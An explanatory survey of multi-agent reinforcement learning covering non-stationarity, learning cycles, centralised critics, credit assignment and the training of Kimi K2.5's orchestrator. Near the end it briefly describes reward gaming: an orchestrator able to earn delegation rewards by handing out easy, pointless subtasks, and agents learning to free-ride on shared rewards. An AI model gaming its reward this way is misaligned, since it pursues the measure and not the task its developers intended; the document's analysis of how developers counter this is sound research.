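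Single-agent methods need fixed transition probabilities and rewards so that past experience is representative of future experience, as *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. When several agents learn at once, each agent's learning changes what the others experience, so standard methods are no longer guaranteed to converge. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change even while its own policy stays the same. When an agent's reward drops, it is also hard to tell whether its own latest change or another agent's was the cause. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) identifies this difficulty as a source of biased estimates.

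The problem is worse for methods that reuse old data. Deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, normally stores a large number of past steps and learns from random samples of them. This practice, called experience replay, steadies training and lets the agent learn more from each attempt. When several agents are learning, the store mixes steps recorded with many versions of the other agents.

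Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried two corrections. One gives each stored step a weight:

$$w = \frac{\text{probability of the others' actions under their present policies}}{\text{probability of those actions when the step was stored}}.$$

Suppose that at the doorway B went half the time when A stored its data and now goes 90% of the time. Steps in which B waited get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and steps in which B went get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A's weighted average for going is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0 = 0.3$, the correct current value. The other correction, a "fingerprint", adds two numbers to each observation, one for how far training had progressed and one for how often the agents were acting at random. The network can then learn that going was worth 1.5 early on and 0.3 later.

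Foerster and colleagues tested both corrections in small StarCraft battles, with a separate agent controlling each soldier. The fingerprint helped a lot when the network had no memory of earlier observations, but the weights helped only slightly. As the agents became less random, most stored actions became very unlikely under the new policies, so only a few steps still had much weight. Networks with a memory gained less from either correction, because they could often infer the stage of training from how randomly the agents were acting. Uncorrected replay beat no replay in every setting.

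### Learning in circles

Agents can fail to settle even when their data are perfectly up to date. Suppose one player chooses a number $x$ and wants the product $xy$ to be large, while the other chooses $y$ and wants it to be small. The equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither can gain by changing its number alone. Both players repeatedly take a small step in whichever direction improves their own result against the other's present number:

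$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.1\,x_t.$$

From (1, 0) they move to (1, −0.1), then (0.99, −0.2), and so on around the equilibrium. When both equations are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = 1.01\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by 1% at every step. After 100 steps, the distance is $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$, and the players have circled the equilibrium about one and a half times. Smaller steps slow the spiral but never turn it inwards. The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors when each player keeps switching to whatever beats the other's last choice.

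Different update rules give very different results in this game:

| Rule | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both players step at once | 1.64 |
| Players step in turn, each seeing the other's latest number | 1.02 |
| Both step at once, using the gradient one step ahead | 0.61 |
| Both step at once, with a pull towards zero | 0.22 |
| Average of the first 100 positions under the first rule | 0.26 |

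When the players take turns updating, they stop moving further from the equilibrium but keep circling it at about their starting distance. The extra-gradient method, which looks one step ahead, brings them closer, but it needs two gradient calculations per step. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists it among several methods that provably converge in two-player games with opposed interests. The pull towards zero (here of strength 0.2) appears to work well partly because the equilibrium is at zero. In another game, it could keep the players away from the equilibrium.

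### The impossibility theorem

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no learning rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, under a particular definition of convergence. A rule here is any continuous function from the players' current policies to their next ones. To converge in this sense, it must leave the players' policies unchanged at every Nash equilibrium. There must also be some measure of remaining distance that falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and is constant across any connected set of equilibria.

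The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. A learning rule that satisfied the definition would carry the whole space of policies into a thin band around the loop. Topology rules out such a continuous flow, because the band has a hole and the space of policies does not. Some starting points must therefore fail to converge in the required sense.

The theorem is less useful to a developer than its title suggests. The game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact numerical coincidences that almost all games lack. For any non-degenerate game, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works, which is to pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. But the players must first find that equilibrium, which is the hard problem they were supposed to solve by learning. The theorem also doesn't cover rules with random steps, which most practical training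 uses. A companion result rules out convergence even to approximate equilibria in a whole range of games, including non-degenerate ones, but it assumes that the players stop at every approximate equilibrium.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the real obstacle is computation. They conjecture that if players could quickly compute each step of a learning rule that converges in every game, then computers could also find Nash equilibria quickly, which most researchers doubt. The conjecture covers even rules that need an enormous number of steps. They proved it for the "walk straight there" rule, but the general conjecture remains open. Nobody yet has a practical rule that is guaranteed to converge in all games, so developers have to check whether each training run has settled.

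### Training centrally and acting separately

Agents that must act on their own can still share information while they train. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of this kind called MADDPG, which gives each agent two networks. The actor is the agent's policy and takes only that agent's own observations as input. The critic estimates how good an action was, using the observations and actions of all the agents during training. The developer discards the critic after training.

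The critic helps because, once it knows all the actions, the other agents' policies no longer affect what happens next:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N).$$

At the doorway, A's critic learns that "A goes, B waits" earns 3 and "both go" earns 0, and these values stay the same when B's policy changes. But A's actor still has to adapt to how often B currently goes, and in a longer task, the value of a position still depends on how the other agents will behave later.

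MAPPO applies the same idea to PPO, a widely used single-agent method that limits how much a policy changes at each update. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compares MAPPO with IPPO, in which the critic sees only what its own agent sees. The two performed about equally on most StarCraft maps, but on a map with 27 soldiers against 30, MAPPO won up to 94% of battles and IPPO 70%. In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, MAPPO and IPPO scored about the same with two players (23.89 and 24.00 points). With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.04 and IPPO 20.75. IPPO's best five-player run reached 22.54, which means that much of the gap came from unreliable training rather than a limit on what IPPO could learn.

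These results suggest that a central critic is most useful when there are many agents, or when each agent's view leaves out something important. But the critic needs well-chosen information. Yu and colleagues found that giving it all the agents' observations joined together worked badly, particularly on maps with many agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) also notes that the method needs central infrastructure during training, which may be infeasible when privacy matters, as it might for cars from competing companies.

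### When independent learners do as well

IPPO's good results surprised researchers because it has no special way to handle changes in the other agents. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues found that IPPO won 80% of battles on the hard map "corridor", while MAPPO won none. Yu and colleagues later won at least 98% of battles on the same map with both methods. The earlier gap therefore reflects how researchers had implemented MAPPO more than it reflects a weakness of central critics.

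PPO's limit on policy changes probably explains much of this. If an action had a probability of 0.5 and the limit is 20%, raising it above 0.6 does not improve the training objective any further. This keeps each agent's changes small enough for the others to adapt to. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the limit, performance was poor on all six maps they tested, and a lower learning rate did not make up for it. Yu and colleagues found that limits looser than 20% often hurt performance, as did reusing each batch of data too many times. They suspect non-stationarity in both cases, though they did not test this directly.

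Independent learners also have fewer combinations to explore. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of two predators and two prey on a grid. Some teams learned a separate table of values for each agent, and others learned a central table covering all 25 joint actions. Both predators and prey did worse with the central table, and the predators using it coordinated no better. The central table did help in one case, on a 5×5 grid, where predators that both carried out its best joint action caught faster prey 42% sooner. Doing this on an 8×8 grid gave no benefit, because the agents had mostly never tried the best joint action. One predator could catch prey alone in this task, so the result may not carry over to tasks that need two.

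The results of other recent comparisons also depend on the task. In the board game studied in *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and kept higher returns. In *CHORUS* (2026), controlling each robot from its own cameras worked better than using one central policy to control both robots from their combined camera views. The central policy should have had the advantage, but its combined input differed from the single-robot data used to train the underlying model.

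### One network for every agent

Agents can also share a single network. Ten identical robots then give it ten times as much training data as one robot would, and *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) reports that the larger batches make training faster and steadier when interactions are simple. IPPO agents usually share a network, so they are less independent than the name implies. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* classes IPPO as centralised training for this reason.

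Robots that share a network act alike when their observations are alike, so they can jam a doorway by all trying to go through at once. Adding an identification number to each robot's observation can fix this, since the network can learn that robot 1 goes first. Sharing a network works less well when the agents have different jobs. In *CocoRNA* (2026), several agents designed different parts of an RNA molecule, and their results were slightly worse when they shared one policy. Separate networks let agents specialise, but *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they usually need more training and that the resources they require grow in proportion to the number of agents. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a compromise in which only agents in the same group share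 a policy.

### Taking turns

The most direct remedy is to train one agent at a time while the others' policies stay fixed, as Song and colleagues do for agents with a shared reward. If B still goes half the time while A trains, A learns to go, and its data stay valid because B's behavior hasn't changed. A then stops learning, and B learns to wait. The robots reach an equilibrium after each has trained once, whereas both learned to go when they trained at the same time.

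Developers of language-model teams have taken up this idea. *SWIRL* (2025), a method for agents that operate mobile phone apps, first trains each agent separately, then improves one at a time while the others stay frozen. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, updating agents in turn never lowers the team's shared return. *SeeUPO* (2026) adds that the order of the turns may matter, because for cooperative games in general, the guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium depends on the order being random.

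In practice these guarantees are weaker than they look. *SAT* (2026) tunes several language models in turn and proves that each step improves the return by at least an estimated gain minus a penalty, apart from a term for estimation error. The penalty is

$$\frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $D$ measures how much the policy changed. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and $D = 0.01$, an ordinary size for an update, the penalty is about 280,000. No policy can earn more than 100 in total under those settings, so the formula guarantees nothing for that step. It still gives a reason to keep steps small, but whether training improves is something the developer has to measure.

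Taking turns is also slow, since ten agents need ten turns to update once each, and every switch makes the next agent's old data out of date. The guarantees cover only agents with a shared return. In the $xy$ game, where the agents do not share a return, taking turns led to endless circling. For cooperative agents, *ACPO* (2026) avoids the wait by treating all their policies as one policy that takes the agent's number as part of its input. It proves an improvement result under which all agents can update independently.

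Agents can instead learn at different speeds, so that the slow one seems almost fixed to the fast one. All the agents keep learning, but the slow one limits how fast the group improves. Different speeds also do not stop cycling. If $x$ moves at a tenth of the speed of $y$ in the $xy$ game, the players still spiral outwards, though more slowly.

Updating agents in turn can also interfere with sharing a network between them. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied methods in which each agent corrects for the changes that earlier agents have just made. If the agents share a network, updating agent 1 also changes agent 3 before its turn, which makes the correction wrong. A developer who combines the two remedies therefore may not get the benefits of both.

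### Averaging over past policies

In the $xy$ game, the average of the first 100 positions was much closer to the equilibrium than the players were. Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, uses this by having each player respond to the average of all its opponent's past actions. These averages converge to an equilibrium in two-player games with opposed interests.

Milionis and colleagues describe systems in which the players' average play converges while their actual play cycles or diverges. Follow-the-Regularised-Leader, the method behind the encouraging sample counts for large groups, can have this problem. Its guarantee applies to average play, and in almost all games its actual play does not settle at an equilibrium in which a player randomises. If a developer releases only the final policies, the guarantee does not cover them.

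Even the average can end up far from the equilibrium. If both players in the $xy$ game keep stepping at once, the spiral grows so large that the average is 1.4 away after 1,000 steps. If they take turns, it is within about 0.02. With neural networks, averaging two networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour, so the developer must store old networks and choose among them at random, or train a new one to imitate the mixture. Training against a stored population of opponents is a related approach.

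The extra work may not improve results. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) trained agents more than 7,000 times across five large games with hidden information. They measured exploitability, how much a perfect opponent could gain against the trained policy. Methods based on fictitious play and two other game-theoretic techniques did not outperform general-purpose methods such as PPO. One likely reason is that PPO usually includes a small reward for staying random, which acts like the pull towards zero in the table above.

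### Recognising an unstable run

The clearest sign of instability in a cooperative team is a shared return that repeatedly rises and falls. The agents may also lose a skill after learning it. In StarCraft experiments by Foerster and colleagues, agents trained without replay data got worse late in training. Once they had nearly stopped acting at random, they learned only from their usual situations, so their estimates were out of date when they reached a different one.

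When agents compete, the return can be a poor measure of progress. An agent playing against its own latest copy wins about half its games whether it is improving, circling or getting worse. A better test is to save copies at intervals and have them play each other. If training is working, later copies beat all the earlier ones. If the third copy beats the second and the second beats the first, but the first beats the third, the agents are circling. Each pairing needs enough games to separate a real difference from chance. In 100 games between equal players, the win rate typically varies by about 5 percentage points either way, so 45 wins are not good evidence of a decline. In 1,000 games it varies by about 1.6 points, so 450 wins would be good evidence.

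Testing saved copies with learning switched off also helps to separate instability from noise. If the return fluctuates during training but the copies score the same over many test episodes, the fluctuations were mostly chance. If the copies' scores differ, the developer can freeze all the agents but one and continue training. If the swings then stop, they probably came from the agents' reactions to each other. If they continue, the likely cause is the remaining agent's own learning or randomness in the task. Cycling also tends to be regular, with one agent's changes following another's after a steady delay. In the $xy$ game, a full cycle takes about 63 steps, and one player trails the other by a quarter of a cycle.

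A sudden change in a policy is weaker evidence of declining performance. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) tracked how much the language models in a team changed between saved copies. Models that made the team's decisions showed brief jumps, even in runs whose performance never declined.

To find out whether instability comes from the method or from chance in one run, the developer must repeat the whole training with different random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the network's starting values. More test games with one trained team cannot replace the repeated training, because those games measure only that team.

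How many seeds are enough depends on how much the runs differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two methods, each method needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. On one hard StarCraft map, Yu, Velu and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for MAPPO over six seeds. At that spread, detecting a 20-point difference would take about 46 runs of each method. MAPPO's lead of 1.6 points over IPPO on that map is therefore no evidence that it is better. On easier maps the standard deviation was often below 2 points, and a handful of runs would do.

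A comparison also needs a minimum number of seeds to reach statistical significance. Suppose a developer runs two methods on the same $n$ seeds. If the methods were equally good, one of them would still win on every seed with probability $2/2^n$. That is 6% for five seeds, so this kind of test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold with only five. With six seeds it can, at 3%, but only if the same method wins on all six. Atif and colleagues used ten seeds, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.2%. They needed ten because some of their predictions covered 24 comparisons, and correcting for that many lowers the threshold for the strongest result to 0.21%.

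A result that holds across all the seeds may still come from a detail of the code. Atif and colleagues found that, on the larger grid, the rule for choosing between equally valued actions determined which method performed best. Ties were common because the agents had visited only about half of the possible states, most of them once or twice. They recommend using the same tie-breaking rule for every method and checking how much of the environment the agents have explored.

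## Working out which agent earned the reward

A shared reward gives agents a common aim but little information about what each should change. Suppose three warehouse robots have to move a crate. Robot A has the only lifting arm, while B and C can each steady the load. The team earns 6 if A lifts and at least one of the others helps, and 0 otherwise. If A and B move the crate while C stands idle, all three receive 6, and an ordinary learning method makes every robot, including C, more likely to repeat what it did. If B and C help but A does not lift, all three receive 0, and B and C learn to help less. Credit assignment methods try to give each robot a signal that reflects its own contribution.

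### Noise from the other agents

Over many attempts these mistakes average out, because A's lifting correlates with success more strongly than C's idling. But larger teams need more attempts. Suppose each robot carries its own parcels and delivers a parcel in half of its attempts, and every robot receives the team's total as its reward. A delivery by robot 1 raises the total by 1. In a team of ten, the other nine robots' deliveries vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9 \times 0.25} = 1.5$, which hides robot 1's effect in any single attempt. In a team of a hundred, the standard deviation is about 5. The variance grows in proportion to the number of other robots, and so does the number of attempts robot 1 needs to detect its effect.

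Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in the direction estimated to raise the reward. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of estimating that direction. One uses a central critic that takes every agent's action as input. The other uses a critic that takes only the agent's own action as input and averages over everyone else's. The paper proves that the central estimate has extra variance, up to a limit that grows in proportion to the number of other agents and to the square of how much their exploratory actions can change the result.

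Lowe and colleagues recommend a central critic during training partly because it is less noisy than learning from raw rewards. This seems to conflict with Kuba and colleagues' result only because Kuba and colleagues compare the central critic with one that already knows the exact average over the other agents' actions. An agent rarely knows that average while the others are still learning.

Learning is harder still when success needs every agent to act together. In a toy example by Lowe and colleagues, $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team earns 1 only if all of them choose 1. After one attempt, agent $i$'s estimated gradient is

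$$R\,(2a_i - 1),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $a_i$ the agent's choice. This is zero unless the team succeeds, so a single attempt points in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$. That is one attempt in 8 for three agents and one in 1,024 for ten. (The paper states the result for a team that succeeds whenever all its members choose alike, but the proof uses the version here. In the version as stated, the true gradient is zero at the starting point, because all-0 and all-1 successes pull equally hard in opposite directions.)

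The failed attempts teach the agents nothing, rather than pushing them the wrong way. As agents join, the variance of the gradient shrinks, but its average shrinks faster than its standard deviation. With ten agents, the average is only about 3% of the standard deviation. Better credit assignment cannot help much here, because there is no credit to assign until the team first succeeds.

### Comparing with what would have happened

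Once a team does succeed sometimes, a natural measure of a robot's contribution is how much worse the team would have done without it. The difference reward of agent $i$ is

$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i),$$

where $G$ is the team's reward, $a_{-i}$ the other agents' actions and $c_i$ a default action such as standing idle. When A and B move the crate while C is idle, A and B each get $6 - 0 = 6$ and C gets $6 - 6 = 0$. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent $i$ did, so any change of action that raises its difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. The drawback is that the developer must know the result of something that did not happen. In a simulator, that can mean one extra run per robot for every attempt.

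COMA, which Jakob Foerster and others published in 2018, gets the comparison from a central critic instead. The critic estimates the team's expected reward $Q$ for any joint action, and agent $i$'s credit is

$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a_i')).$$

The sum, called the counterfactual baseline, is the average result over the actions agent $i$ might have taken under its current policy, with the other agents' actions held fixed. If each robot works half the time, and A and B move the crate without C, then A's baseline is $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 0 = 3$ and its credit is $6 - 3 = 3$. B also gets 3. C gets 0, because the result would have been 6 whether or not it worked. COMA needs neither a default action nor extra runs, but errors in its critic's estimates make the credit less accurate.

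Kuba and colleagues showed that this baseline reduces the noise from the other agents but leaves noise from the agent's own exploration. Suppose B is helping and A now lifts 90% of the time, so A's baseline is 5.4. Lifting earns A a credit of 0.6 and idling earns −5.4. A policy-gradient update also gives more weight to rare actions, here a factor of 0.9 for idling and 0.1 for lifting. The resulting push towards lifting is $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ after a lift and $5.4 \times 0.9 = 4.86$, or 81 times as large, after an idle attempt.

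Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that gives the least variance, which puts more weight on actions that would move the policy further. In this example the baseline is 0.6, and the push is 0.54 whichever action A takes. Adding a practical version of this baseline to COMA and to a multi-agent form of PPO made training steadier and improved results in StarCraft and in simulated robot control.

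### Splitting up a value or a reward

QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and others introduced in 2018, never calculates credit explicitly. Each agent has a network that estimates the value $Q_i$ of its own actions from what it can observe. A mixing network, which sees the full state during training, combines these values into an estimate $Q_{tot}$ of the team's result. Training fits only $Q_{tot}$ to the shared reward, under the restriction

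$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Raising one agent's value can therefore never lower the team's. When each agent picks its own highest-value action, together they pick the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$, without searching through all the combinations.

An earlier method, VDN, adds the agents' values. For the crate, the sum that fits best when all eight combinations of working and idling are weighted equally predicts a reward of 3 when A lifts alone, although the true reward is 0. QMIX can represent the crate correctly because helping never makes the result worse. It cannot represent the doorway, where going is good if the other robot waits but bad if the other robot also goes.

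In the version where either passing order earns both robots 5, QMIX's restriction allows more than one closest fit when each combination of actions appears equally often in the data. One gives "both go" a value of 3.3, the same as either successful order. Another correctly ranks "A goes, B waits" first but gives the reverse order a value of only 1.7. QMIX can therefore learn a passing order, but closeness of fit doesn't favour that over a jam.

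A Shapley share, named after Lloyd Shapley, divides the whole reward among the agents. Imagine the robots joining the job one at a time, and credit each with the increase in reward when it joins. Its share is the average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(\text{earlier agents and } i) - v(\text{earlier agents}) \big],$$

where $v$ is the reward that a given set of robots would earn. If all three robots work on the crate, A completes a successful team in four of the six orders and B and C in one each, so their shares are 4, 1 and 1.

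| Credit to A, B and C | All three work | A and B work, C is idle |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Difference reward | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 0 |
| COMA, each working half the time | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Shapley share | 4, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 0 |

When all three robots work, the difference reward gives B and C nothing, because the team could spare either of them. It could not spare both, so a developer who removed every robot with a zero would leave A unable to move the crate. Shapley shares avoid this, but they can reward unnecessary work. If A and B are already moving the crate, C raises its own share from 0 to 1 by joining in, although the team earns no more. Shapley shares also take a lot of computation, because ten agents form 1,024 possible sets. Developers therefore usually estimate the shares from a sample of orders.

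### One average for different jobs

In language-model teams, the agents often do different jobs and take part in different numbers of attempts. Many developers train them with GRPO, which has the team attempt the same question several times and compares the results. If attempt $i$ earns a reward $R^i$, every agent's outputs in that attempt receive the same credit, $(R^i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across the attempts.

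Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, traced one source of unstable training to this shared average. Agent $k$'s gradient from one output is its credit times a vector $z$, which describes how the policy would have to change to make that output more likely. If the size of $z$ is unrelated to the reward, the mean squared size of the gradient is proportional to the mean of $(R - \mu)^2/\sigma^2$ over agent $k$'s own outputs. Those outputs have their own mean reward $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. Writing $R - \mu$ as $(R - \mu_k) + (\mu_k - \mu)$ and squaring makes the cross term average to zero, which leaves

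$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The exact result also has a term for any relationship between the reward and the size of $z$. Feng and colleagues report that this term is often much smaller.

Suppose a programming team succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts. It calls a repair agent only when something has gone wrong, which happens in 10 of the attempts, and 3 of those 10 succeed. The variance of a success-or-failure reward is $p(1-p)$, so $\sigma^2 = 0.09$ across all attempts and $\sigma_k^2 = 0.21$ across those that call the repair agent. The two success rates, 0.9 and 0.3, differ by 0.6, so the factor is $(0.21 + 0.6^2)/0.09 \approx 6.3$. Because the factor applies to the squared gradient, the repair agent's typical update is about $\sqrt{6.3} \approx 2.5$ times as large as it would be with a factor of 1.

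The repair agent gets a credit of +0.33 for a success and −3 for a failure, although it may have rescued three attempts that would otherwise have failed. In theory, subtracting the wrong average does not change the direction of learning over many samples, but it makes individual updates large and erratic. Feng and colleagues address this by comparing each agent's rewards with the mean and standard deviation of its own outputs, which sets the factor to 1. The repair agent then gets +1.53 for a success and −0.65 for a failure.

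They tested the remedy on two teams. In the two-agent maths team, one agent solves problems and the other accepts the solution or asks for a new one. The three-agent team answers questions by searching. The scores are average accuracy over 16 attempts per question.

| Ordinary GRPO → each agent's own average | Agents share one model | Each agent has its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 56.8% → 59.0% | 57.5% → 61.1% |
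| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 62.3% | 58.1% → 60.7% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% → 36.7% | 34.5% → 36.9% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% → 42.5% | 28.0% → 43.8% |

The paper reports gains of 5.6% on maths and 15.2% on search relative to the ordinary scores, which average about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the search gain comes from one setting, in which the team trained with ordinary GRPO learned never to call its search agent. In the other three search settings, the average gain was under 2 points. The remedy therefore gives a small, consistent improvement and may prevent an occasional collapse, but one collapse is too little evidence to estimate how often collapses happen.

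The remedy corrects the size of each agent's updates but does not identify which agent earned the reward, so a useless agent in a successful attempt still gets positive credit. It also needs enough data about each agent. In a group of eight attempts, the repair agent above would appear less than once on average, and an agent that appears in only one attempt has no other reward to compare its own with.

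### Credit for each report

When an orchestrator sends out several subagents, each returns a report, and a developer can judge these reports one by one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained a main agent and its subagents together this way. During training, a separate language model with access to the correct answer labelled each report helpful, neutral or harmful. The main agent received the team's credit $A$ unchanged, while the labels filtered what each subagent received:

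$$\text{helpful: } \max(A, 0), \qquad \text{neutral: } A, \qquad \text{harmful: } \min(A, 0).$$

A helpful report in a failed attempt is therefore not penalised, and a misleading one in a successful attempt earns nothing. Wu and colleagues compared four versions of a model on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The last column counts tool calls made in sequence. When subagents work in parallel, it includes only the subagent that took the most steps.

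| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Main agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| All agents, shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| All agents, credit per report | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

With shared credit, fewer of the subagents' reports were helpful and more were harmful than before training. This would be expected if training rewarded bad reports whenever the main agent succeeded in spite of them. The differences in accuracy are less convincing. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and a 1-point gain over the starting model could easily be chance. The improvement in report quality is too large to be chance, but the labels come from the same kind of judge that guided the training, so part of it may reflect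 that judge's biases. The fall in the number of steps does not depend on the judge's ratings of the reports.

*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the critic to describe in words how each agent helped or hurt. Other model calls then use these comments to revise the agents' written instructions. In Pistonball, a game in which a row of pistons moves a ball and each piston sees only its own part of the scene, LangMARL's lead over the next-best method, TextGrad, grew from 3.7 reward points with ten pistons to 8.6 with twenty. TextGrad also revises instructions from written feedback but does not assign credit to individual agents. The growing lead fits the idea that assigning credit matters more in larger teams, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

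A judge that reads only the logs may be unable to tell whether an agent helped at all. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) proves this with a small example. Suppose a hidden fault is present in half of the tasks, a team calls a checking agent exactly when the fault is present, the logs do not record the fault, and every attempt succeeds. The checker might be essential when the fault is present and harmless otherwise, or it might be unnecessary when the fault is present and ruin the work when it is absent. The logs would be identical in both cases, but calling the checker on every task would help half the time in the first case and do damage half the time in the second.

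To work out how much a decision contributed to the reward, researchers can restore the situation just before it, then compare the results with that decision and with an alternative. For language-model agents, this means restoring the conversation as well as files, web pages and other hidden state. Researchers have done little work on credit assignment for teams. Only four of the 56 core methods that Zhang found up to July 2026 were for several agents.

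### How Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5's orchestrator

Moonshot AI avoided much of the problem by training only one member of the team. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), describes an orchestrator that learns when to create subagents and what to ask of them. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, so they do not learn, and the training process handles their answers like any other information from the environment. According to the report, Moonshot chose this design because training all the agents together is unstable and because a correct final answer does not show that every subagent did its part well. Training begins with small subagents, which take less compute to run, and later moves to larger ones.

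The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term measures how well the team did the task. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Without it, the orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself, which the report calls "serial collapse", and never learn when delegation would help. But this reward also encourages it to create subagents without dividing the task usefully, so the second term rewards finished subtasks. The orchestrator could still earn both rewards by handing out easy, pointless subtasks, so the developers reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, leaving only the reward for the task result.

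The developers also limited how long a task could take, measured in "critical steps":

$$\sum_t \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big).$$

At each stage $t$, this adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If three subagents take 10, 10 and 40 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the stage counts as 41 steps. Dividing the same 60 subagent steps equally would reduce the count to 21. A fourth subagent that spends 15 steps duplicating another's work changes neither total, so the limit favors evenly divided work but does not discourage waste.

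On searches that cover many items, *Kimi K2.5* reports that the trained team was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct items found with the share of found items that are correct, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. These figures measure the whole system, not the contribution of each part of the reward. The report's description of the reward omits the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and the schedule for reducing them. Zhang adds that the public material lacks the details of the optimiser, data and ablations (runs with one component removed) that others would need to reproduce the training.

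Freezing the subagents also has drawbacks. They cannot adapt to the orchestrator's instructions, and Wu and colleagues point out that if a developer then uses the newly trained model in both roles, the orchestrator no longer has the subagents it learned to work with. Training only the main agent lowered accuracy by 2 points in their experiment, but they did not use Moonshot's reward, so the experiment did not test Moonshot's method.

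*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, tested ten models as orchestrators with the same pool of subagents. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. A lasting effect of rewarding Kimi K2.5 for creating subagents could explain this. However, Qwen3.5 also ran unusually many subagents, and orchestrators in the benchmark could not do any work themselves, whereas Kimi K2.5 normally can.

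### Gamed rewards

Free-riding is most likely when agents divide a reward but are penalized individually for their own effort. Suppose a piece of work adds 5 to the team's total reward, and the agent that does it receives a penalty of 1. If ten agents split the total equally, the agent gains 0.5 and loses 1, so it learns to leave the work to the others. If every agent receives the full total, the agent gains more than it loses, but noise from the other nine may obscure the effect of its work. A difference reward also gives the agent the full 5, and it removes most of that noise.

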